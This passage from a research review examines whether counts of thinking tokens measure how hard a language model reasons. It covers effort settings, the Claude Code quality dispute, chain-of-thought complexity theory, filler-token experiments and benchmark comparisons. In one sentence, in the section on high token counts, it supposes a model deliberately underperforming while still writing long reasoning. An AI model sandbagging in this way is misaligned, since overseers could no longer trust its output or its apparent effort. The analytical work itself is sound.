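The choice of measure can also hide a model's response to the effort setting. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents sequences of five tasks and divides all the tokens they generate by the number of tasks they solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated between 1,580 and 1,686 tokens per solved task at every effort level, but it solved an average of 3.4 tasks per sequence at the lowest level and all 5 at the highest, so its total output rose by roughly half. Claude Sonnet 5 generated 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, more than at medium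 (9,741) or high (11,652). Because the total includes tokens from failed tasks, a model that thinks less but fails more often can appear less efficient.

### A ceiling, a multiplier or a price

Researchers disagree about what these settings do in general. Hu and Wang concluded that an effort level only sets a ceiling on how much a model thinks. GPT-OSS used about as many tokens on arithmetic at high effort as at low. Longer problems showed larger differences between levels, but the differences between types of task were much larger still. Hu and Wang argue that the model learned in training how much to think about each kind of problem.

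Sun and colleagues concluded that effort behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation". They looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not have produced more successes. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, raising the level from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5.

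If the setting were a ceiling, a model that solved a problem well below the lower limit would use the same number of tokens at both levels, but many easy tasks in Sun and colleagues' tests cost more at higher levels. If it were a fixed multiplier, the ratio between levels would be the same for every kind of task, but GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose by a factor of 2.51 on Terminal-Bench and 4.54 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. These costs also include the input that the model reprocesses on every call. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, so some of the increase came from longer runs rather than more thinking per call.

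Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token, according to developers' reports collected by Sun and colleagues. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 65 percent. Those tokens would add 0.05 to the expected reward before the penalty. The model would therefore do better to stop if the penalty were 0.1 per thousand tokens, and to continue if it were 0.01. If the model is already 99.9 percent likely to be right, another 1,000 tokens can add at most 0.001, so it would do better to stop under either penalty.

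A model that responded perfectly to a penalty on token use would use the same number of tokens on trivial problems at every effort level, and more on hard problems at high effort. The arithmetic results for GPT-OSS fit this pattern, though OpenAI hasn't said it trained the model this way. The extra tokens used on easy tasks don't fit it, unless the models failed to detect that they had already succeeded. Other developers use different methods, so one description is unlikely to cover every model. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and DeepSeek combined models it had trained with different length penalties.

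### Why models miss the number

The best-supported explanation for poor adherence is that most training doesn't reward staying within budget, as the contrast between R1 and L1 suggests. s1 was trained on examples whose prompts stated a budget, but it still ignored budgets. Rewarding only correctness also encourages models to exceed their budgets, because a model that reaches the limit without an answer earns nothing if it stops but might earn 1 if it continues.

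Another common explanation for poor adherence is that models can't count their own tokens. A model doesn't receive a running total as it generates, so to follow a budget it has to keep an internal estimate of how many tokens it has used. L1 received no reminders, so a trained model can evidently form a usable estimate. It is less clear whether untrained models can, because they might miss their budgets either by estimating badly or by ignoring a good estimate. A researcher could separate the two by interrupting a model at random points and asking how many tokens it has used.

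A visible countdown gives a model the token count it otherwise lacks. Wen and colleagues report that the original model followed budgets poorly and that BudgetThinker followed them much better. But they combined BudgetThinker's countdown reminders with training on length, so the improvement can't be attributed to the countdown alone.

Models also don't know in advance how long a problem will take. In the running example, the model may have reached token 1,000 with half the problem unsolved, and then had to guess the answer or exceed its budget. Whether a budget is tight also depends on the model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that six models run without a fixed limit averaged from 4,844 tokens (Gemini-3-Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen-3.6-Plus). A budget of 8,000 tokens would therefore be generous for Gemini-3-Flash but very tight for Qwen-3.6-Plus.

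This last explanation is more convincing for exam problems than for the overshoot on GSM8K. A different model, with 7 billion parameters, kept nearly all its accuracy on GSM8K when Oladri and colleagues stopped its thinking at 256 tokens. Qwen3-8B may therefore have reached many of its answers within 256 tokens and used the remaining tokens to check them.

### The Claude Code dispute

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had begun thinking less and doing worse work. They had no count of thinking tokens to check this, so one user estimated the count.

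*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), published by the GitHub user benvanik, analyzes 6,852 session logs from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's data. The text of the thinking disappeared from the logs during March, but each block of thinking still had a signature, a string of characters attached to it. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two correlated almost perfectly. The median length of thinking estimated from the signatures was 2,200 characters per block up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. At four characters per token, the median fell from about 550 tokens to about 150.

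The analysis linked the decline in quality to the change that hid Claude's thinking. bcherny, replying as "Boris from the Claude Code team", wrote that this change affected only what users saw. He pointed instead to Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking on February 9 and its lowering of the default effort to medium on March 3. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the default went from high to medium, but dates the change to March 4. Anthropic lowered the default because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster.

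Fortune (2026) said that Anthropic had made the change quietly, and reported a spokesperson's reply that it was in the changelog, the public list of updates. Anthropic says that a message in the program also explained it. After complaints, the company displayed the effort level more prominently, but most users stayed on medium.

The lower default can't explain most of the estimated decline, because thinking was already down 67 percent in late February. The larger fall came after February 9, when a new model and adaptive thinking were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated using the logs. A lower median per block also doesn't necessarily mean less thinking per task, since Claude could have divided the same amount among more and shorter blocks. The user's work had changed too, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in early March,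 across ten projects.

The logs also show that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12 and only 2.0 after March 8. Hallie (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort controls how many files Claude reads as well as how long it thinks, so a lower effort level could explain the drop. But the ratio had fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default changed.

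Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 and called the medium default "the wrong tradeoff". It also found two other causes of the complaints. From March 26 to April 10, a bug deleted Claude's earlier thinking from some conversations on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. From April 16 to 20, an instruction to write briefly lowered the quality of the code Claude wrote. The bug could have caused these problems without shortening Claude's new thinking, so even an exact count of thinking tokens might not have revealed it.

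## What a token count can and cannot measure in principle

In the Claude Code dispute, users took a fall in thinking tokens as a sign that Claude was trying less hard. This is a natural inference, because a model does more computation when it generates more tokens, and computer scientists have proved that intermediate tokens let it solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

### What intermediate tokens make possible

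A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it has only that many stages to work out the answer. If it writes down an intermediate result first, the next forward pass (a run through the layers) can start from that result.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to give their final order. If the model writes out the order after every swap, it only has to apply one swap to the order it has just written. If it answers immediately, its layers have to combine the whole list of swaps, however long the list is.

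*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how many intermediate tokens transformers, the networks behind most current language models, need for different kinds of problem. The results depend on how the number of tokens grows with input length, $n$.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve |
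| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly some others |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cups belong in the third row because they have only 120 possible orders and the model needs to track only the current one. For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem where so few tokens would help.

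These results assume that the model stores its numbers with a precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of what transformers can do with intermediate tokens also assumes a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) and a slightly more general version of the usual normalization step. The claim that a model needs the tokens depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹.

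Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations modulo a prime, which keeps the set of numbers finite. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly at every problem size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out a correct step-by-step solution to an arithmetic expression of any length. Feng and colleagues explain this through "effective depth". Each generated token goes back in as input, so the chain of dependent computations grows with the length of the solution while the number of layers stays the same.

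There is also no length beyond which extra tokens stop adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any reasonable function $r(n)$ that is at least $n$,

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

where $\text{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with at most a constant multiple of $r(n)$ intermediate tokens. Some problems, for example, are out of reach with a number of tokens proportional to $n$ but solvable with $n^{1.01}$. Known translations between transformers and ordinary computers gave a much weaker result, in which the number of tokens had to rise to its ninth power. Le and colleagues closed the gap by adding meaningless symbols to the input, so that a long computation becomes short relative to its input.

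These theorems are the best argument for counting tokens, but they concern what a transformer with the right weights could do. They don't show that training finds those weights or that a model uses its tokens well. They also ignore constant factors. A model that uses $2n$ tokens on every problem is in the same class as one that uses $n$, so the hierarchy can't show whether the running example's 1,400 tokens did more than 1,000 would have.

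### Why equal counts can mean unequal computation

The amount of computation per token depends on the model. Each parameter a model uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Generating $T$ tokens with a model that uses $N$ parameters per token therefore takes about $2NT$ operations.

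A model with 5 billion active parameters performs 2 × 5 billion × 10,000 operations, or 100 trillion, to generate 10,000 tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters performs the same number of operations to generate only 1,000 tokens.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 groups of parameters called experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token, as *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) explains. About 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. In Verma's test with a budget of 256 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average token count was within 10 percent of Qwen3-8B's, but Qwen3-8B did nearly three times as much arithmetic because it uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token.

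Later tokens also cost more than earlier ones, because attention compares each new token with all the tokens before it. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) estimates the operations for one token at context length $L$ as

$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L$$

where $n_{\text{heads}}$ is the number of attention units in each layer and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of each one. Suppose that the model with 5 billion active parameters has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of size 128. Attention then adds about 5 percent to the cost of a token when 1,000 tokens come before it, and 52 percent when 10,000 do. Beyond about 19,000 tokens, attention costs more than everything else in the formula. The 32,000th token takes 2.7 times as much arithmetic as the first.

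*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left the attention term out of its estimates of training compute, which was reasonable because its models were wide and used about 1,000 tokens of context. Reasoning runs are often far longer. *Kinetics* (2025), which studied models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and counted memory reads as well as computation, found that attention dominated the total when models generated long chains of reasoning or many attempts.

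For runs of the same model, a token count can be a good approximation of computation. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* describes a method that interrupts a model's reasoning to ask for provisional answers. The interruptions added 45 to 85 percent to the original reasoning's token count and 43 to 83 percent to its operation count, so a researcher would have reached the same conclusion with either unit.

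Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic says that the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the upper end, the reasoning in the running example would go from 1,400 tokens to 1,890 without a word changing. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared tokenizers on Wikipedia articles and found that Claude Opus 4.8 needed 11 percent more tokens than the median model for Bulgarian and 92 percent more for German. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites a finding that the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The extra tokens do take extra computation, so the count remains a fair guide to the computation used, but it is a poor guide to how much reasoning the text contains.

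A total count also doesn't show how a system divided its tokens. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens and one attempt of 10,000 have the same total. The ten attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits for about 1,000 forward passes instead of 10,000, and attention takes about a tenth as much computation. But no attempt can build on another's results, so their effective depth, as Feng and colleagues describe it, is that of a 1,000-token chain. Which is better depends on the problem. On grade-school mathematics, Ghosal and colleagues got much better results from many short attempts than from one long attempt.

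*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a protocol that doesn't yet include results. Zhu and Wang plan to compare one long attempt with several short ones under the same total reasoning budget. They call tokens "workload units, not universal compute units" and will record time, memory and energy separately, because energy per token varies with the model, hardware and workload.

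### Tokens without reasoning, and reasoning without tokens

Even an exact count of operations wouldn't show whether the operations helped. Researchers have studied this by replacing a model's reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. The model still runs a forward pass for every dot, but the dots contain nothing about the problem.

The first results suggested that filler was useless. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced its reasoning with dots, varying the length from zero to the number of tokens in the longest of 100 sampled chains. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets, and it fell slightly on two. Written reasoning, however, raised accuracy on a set of algebra problems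 from 28 to 43 percent.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters, can learn to use dots to solve a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum and carrying nothing. The numbers 12, 30 and 68 qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots between the puzzle and the answer, but without them it failed on long lists even after five times as much training.

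Pfau and colleagues explain how this could work. At each dot, the model can add one pair of numbers and, in the next layer, check whether a third number completes the sum. No dot depends on the result at another, so the model can process all the pairs in parallel. Filler is limited, however, because a dot doesn't record an intermediate result as text that the next forward pass could start from. Even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays within TC⁰, whereas written intermediate steps can take it beyond that class. Training was also difficult, and the model learned to use the dots only from examples that divided the puzzle into parallel parts.

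Some recent models benefit from filler without any training for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open-weight models that had to answer without writing any reasoning. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 percent and Kimi K2's from 18.4 to 36.4 percent. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on simple addition questions, but scrambled sequences worked less well. The gains levelled off with very long filler and then shrank. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on another.

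Brauer and colleagues also looked for the calculation inside the models. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear in the model's internal state at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model answered correctly but was missing when it answered incorrectly, even though both numbers were usually still there. The researchers then copied the internal state at the dots from one problem into another. This sometimes changed the second problem's answer to match the first's, which is good evidence that the model was using what it had stored there. As Pfau and colleagues' account would predict, the pattern looked more like a single forward pass spread over several positions than like a written derivation.

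Other results are more mixed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent, but GPT-5.2's fell from 33.2 to 30.9 percent and Qwen3-235B's barely changed. The type of filler also mattered. When the task was to count variables in code, a list of animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did, although the two had about the same number of tokens.

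Baherwani and colleagues caution that the extra computation may not explain all of these gains, because filler also changes the positions of later tokens and how the model distributes its attention. In one test, filler helped even when the model could not use the question while processing the filler, and so could not have been working on the problem at those tokens. Filler also helped much less than written reasoning did on the same problems. Still, the experiments together show that two runs with equal token counts and nearly equal amounts of arithmetic can differ greatly in what the model works out.

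A model can also reason without producing additional tokens. Baherwani and colleagues describe a method by Hao and others that feeds the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers it would normally turn into a token, straight back in as the next input. Another method gradually removes the written reasoning steps during training until the model answers without them, and it reached over 50 percent accuracy on GSM8K. A third runs the text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. If a model goes through its layers eight times per token, a count that assumes one pass will understate its computation by a factor of about eight. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens that don't form words. These could be counted, but there is no reason to expect 100 of them to correspond to 100 tokens of English.

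### Spending is different from trying

Whether a model is trying depends on when it stops thinking. In the early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed an influential criterion for stopping called the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further thought minus a penalty for that thought. A system that follows this criterion stops when no further computation would improve the decision enough to outweigh the penalty. The per-token penalty in Inkling's training rewards the same behavior.

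If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token costs $c$, the value of $t$ more tokens is

$$V(t) = p(t) - p(0) - ct$$

where $p(0)$ is the chance that the answer is correct if the model stops now and $p(t)$ is the chance after $t$ more tokens. When $p(0)$ is almost 1, a model that answers at once is trying as hard as the task deserves, with no thinking tokens at all.

The rule is harder to apply when progress comes in jumps. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right and has started an 800-token check that will raise the chance to 90 percent, but only if the model finishes it. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the next 400 tokens have a net value of −0.04, while the next 800 have a net value of +0.22. A model that looks only 400 tokens ahead will stop too soon, despite following the rule at every point. An observer could mistake its short run for a lack of effort when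 the cause is poor planning.

The answer also depends on whose trade-off between token use and answer quality we apply. A model trained with a high penalty per token may stop when more reasoning is no longer worth that penalty, while a user with an important medical question would gladly have paid for more. The user could reasonably complain that the model hadn't tried hard enough, even though it did what its training rewarded.

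A high token count is just as ambiguous. *The Reasoning Tax* reports that a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens on a test where the reasoning version generated 48,000. The paper excluded the pair from its averages because the model had probably malfunctioned, for example by repeating itself in a loop. If so, most of those tokens had almost no chance of improving an answer. A model that deliberately underperforms may also generate many tokens, since it can reason at any length and still give a bad answer.

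### How to test a measure of effort

A measure of effort should at least change with the effort setting. Token counts usually do, but they would also rise if the model only repeated itself more at higher settings.

The measure should also rise with difficulty for the same system. Researchers need to define difficulty independently of the model's token use, or the test becomes circular. Feng and colleagues' arithmetic expressions would be suitable, because adding operations makes them harder in a known way. The test should use problems the model has a realistic chance of solving. On a hopeless problem, a system that allocates effort sensibly stops early, so a fall in effort there would not count against the measure.

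Padding a chain of thought with repeated or irrelevant sentences should not change a measure of effort. A token count fails this test by definition, since every inserted token raises it. The filler experiments complicate the test, because text that looks useless to a reader may help the model calculate. The researcher therefore has to check that adding or removing the text doesn't change the model's accuracy before treating it as padding. Measures taken from inside the model, such as the deep-thinking ratio, need the same check.

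A measure of effort also has to be distinct from a measure of ability. If a strong model solves a problem in 300 tokens and a weak one needs 3,000, the weak model may be trying ten times as hard, or each may be using what it needs. One way to investigate is to give the models different problems, chosen so that both have about the same chance of success, and compare how close each comes to using all the thinking that would help. Another is to train one model on a type of problem until it becomes more skilled. Its token count may fall even though it is just as ready as before to keep thinking when that would help.

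The most informative test of an effort measure is whether it predicts how much a run would improve with more tokens. Researchers can measure that improvement by resuming finished runs. It should be large where the measure indicates low effort and small where it indicates full effort. A token count alone can't predict this. If two runs each use 1,400 tokens, one may have stopped just before finding an error, while the other may have finished its work 1,000 tokens earlier.

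Several of the studies that compare token use with accuracy check whether the two correlate, but the correlation is hard to interpret because problem difficulty affects both. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy problems right using 500 tokens each, and 50 of 100 hard problems right using 4,000 tokens each. Across all 200 problems, token use correlates negatively with accuracy. But if the model would have gotten only 20 of the hard problems right by stopping at 500 tokens, the extra tokens produced 30 more correct answers.

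Longer runs can also be more accurate even when the extra tokens don't help. If a model writes a long summary whenever it is already confident, its longer runs will be more accurate, but removing the summaries would not make it less accurate. Differences in ability further complicate comparisons between models. The number of parameters, for example, may correlate well with accuracy, but it is not a measure of effort.

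Zhu and Wang note that dividing accuracy by tokens to measure efficiency can't separate the possible causes of a short response, such as a more compact tokenizer, a premature answer, a different strategy or a run that the software cut off. To learn whether more thinking would have helped, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking on the same problems and compare the answers.

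## Observed token use, task difficulty and accuracy

In most published studies of token use, researchers give models a set of problems, let each model stop on its own, and record how many tokens it used and whether its answer was correct. These data can show whether token use rises with difficulty and which models reach a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but not whether more thinking would have helped.

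### Harder problems usually take more tokens

Logic puzzles are convenient for testing this because researchers can make them harder without changing the rules. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the average number of tokens per response, with accuracy in brackets.

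| Model | Trivial | Easy for humans | Normal for humans | Hard for humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (83.8%) | 10,180 (69.5%) | 17,274 (58.1%) | 19,862 (5.7%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (69.5%) | 19,033 (44.8%) | 23,104 (21.0%) | 23,609 (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77.1%) | 20,633 (53.3%) | 27,038 (44.8%) | 36,787 (0.0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77.1%) | 29,714 (56.2%) | 43,751 (41.0%) | 61,307 (1.0%) |

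Every model used more tokens at each harder level. The increase from trivial to hard ranged from 2.3 times for Qwen3 235B to 5.8 times for Kimi K2. The difficulty levels are based on the puzzles themselves, so the result isn't circular. Larger puzzles have longer solutions (a 9 × 9 Sudoku has 81 cells), but writing them out would account for only a small part of an increase of tens of thousands of tokens.

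Questions about images show the same tendency. In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on MMMU, a test covering 30 subjects, and sampled ten responses to each question. Token use rose with difficulty, but the models also thought at length when they had little to gain. On easy questions, turning thinking on roughly doubled the smaller models' median token count but improved accuracy only modestly. On one question, the 32-billion-parameter model was wrong in all ten attempts with thinking, while the version without thinking answered correctly in a single token.

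The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research that found the opposite of the general pattern in some cases. However, the research's benchmark began with only 40 tasks, and the researchers left out proprietary models because of the cost.

### Comparison with human response times

Researchers can also define a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same seven types of problem. These included arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They timed the people and counted the models' thinking tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they didn't use the models'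 processing time because it depends more on the hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

Hu and Wang cite figures for DeepSeek-R1 in which the correlation between token counts and response times averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times among problems of the same type (0.57² is 0.32). The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven averages, and the contrast between very quick arithmetic and very slow grid puzzles would make it high almost regardless of the tasks in between.

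The correlation also varies by task. Wang (2026) reanalysed the released data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models on the grid puzzles. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate thinking region, the correlation was −0.05.

Two later studies found the relationship in other tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found it in three leading models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about the best explanation for a set of facts. Question length might have explained the relationship, because longer questions take people longer to read and could lead models to write more. Length correlated with response time at 0.67, so the researchers predicted both token counts and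 response times from question length, then correlated what the predictions left unexplained. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation remained highly significant.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that such correlations don't show that the models reason as people do. When they varied how long GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the original tasks, accuracy barely changed on five. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as one-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. They suggest that models have seen harder problems paired with longer solutions in training and may be reproducing that pattern.

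The first result is consistent with the correlation, because a model can use more tokens on harder problems and still use more than it needs on all of them. Removing some would then leave accuracy unchanged. But the result means the correlation can't show that the extra tokens were necessary. The second result comes from only 12 sums. OpenAI's tokenizers also usually represent one-digit and two-digit numbers as a single token each, so the larger sums wouldn't necessarily take more tokens to write.

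Hu and Wang examined arithmetic in more detail, comparing problems that differed in the operation, the number of digits, how many numbers were combined, and whether the solver had to carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version took more tokens. Carrying slowed people significantly when the problems were written in numerals but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference. A model that wrote a standard amount for each type of problem wouldn't produce such a specific result, but one that had learned finer patterns from its training data might.

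Long reasoning text alone isn't enough to produce the match with human response times. In earlier work that Hu and Wang describe, models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation of 0.64 with those times, while smaller models that had learned to imitate their written reasoning averaged 0.34.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known evidence that token use can fall as problems get harder comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). The paper tested the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could generate up to 64,000 tokens per response.

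On easy puzzles, models without thinking did about as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and accuracy collapsed for both on the hardest. The reasoning models used more thinking tokens as difficulty increased, then fewer as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues treated the token count as reasoning effort and interpreted the fall as a limit on how far that effort scales. Berdoz and colleagues call the fall "counterintuitive".

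In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and $N$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves, so difficulty did not depend only on the length of the solution.

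In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move, and that with enough disks the full list exceeds the token limit. The table shows how quickly this happens, assuming 10 tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would complete the puzzle if it got each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistakes |
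|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

With 13 disks or more, the list of moves alone would exceed 64,000 tokens. Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that generates the moves for 15 disks, and they succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, which is easier than carrying it out for thousands of steps without an error.

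Lawsen's other objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, each person has an agent and can't be with anyone else's agent unless their own is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

Both objections are correct, but they explain only part of the result. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had collapsed by about 10 disks, where the full list of moves would still fit within the limit even if the model wrote it once while thinking and again in its answer. Claude also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution. A token limit wouldn't directly make token use fall, since runs that reached it would all be about the maximum length. It could do so indirectly if a model stopped early because the full list would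 be too long, and Lawsen cites outputs containing statements that the list was being abbreviated for that reason. Stopping early would then be sensible, so the falling token count doesn't show that the models had stopped trying.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) tested the two objections separately. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs, so the unsolvable cases had made the original results look much worse. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when the researchers let them produce the solution in stages, so output length did not fully explain their difficulty.

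Berdoz and colleagues' results make it unlikely that token use generally falls near the point of failure. Between the normal and hard levels, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, but token use rose by 2 percent for Qwen3 235B, 15 percent for GPT-5, 36 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 40 percent for Kimi K2. The study used different puzzles and mostly newer models than Apple's, so its results don't contradict Apple's measurements. Rising token use doesn't show that effort is well directed either, since Kimi K2 averaged more than 61,000 tokens on the hard puzzles and solved one percent of them.

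### Comparisons between models

GPT-5 was the most accurate model and used the fewest tokens at every level of Berdoz and colleagues' benchmark. Overall, it solved 54.3 percent of the puzzles with an average of 12,867 tokens, while Kimi K2 solved 43.8 percent with 36,343. GPT-5 probably used fewer tokens because it was better at the puzzles and needed fewer steps, so the token counts don't show that it put in only about a third as much effort as Kimi K2.

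*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares models in this way, and its current version includes models up to GPT-5.5. It has 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science, and counts all the tokens in the response, including the answer. These are some of the results.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 |
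| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 1,615 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | about 116,000 |

Across the 15 entries in the main leaderboard, which omits Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between tokens used and accuracy is 0.04, so a model's token use gives almost no indication of how its accuracy ranks. DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for nearly the same accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 and was only 1.5 percentage points less accurate.

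The smaller of the two Qwen3.5 models used 4.4 times as many tokens as the larger one and solved less than a third as many problems. The gap in computation is narrower, because the larger model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. If the smaller one uses all 9 billion of its parameters, it did about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per problem, not counting attention. Some of the smaller model's tokens may have been repetition. Du and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make a model repeat itself, and a few responses that ran to the length limit would raise the average considerably.

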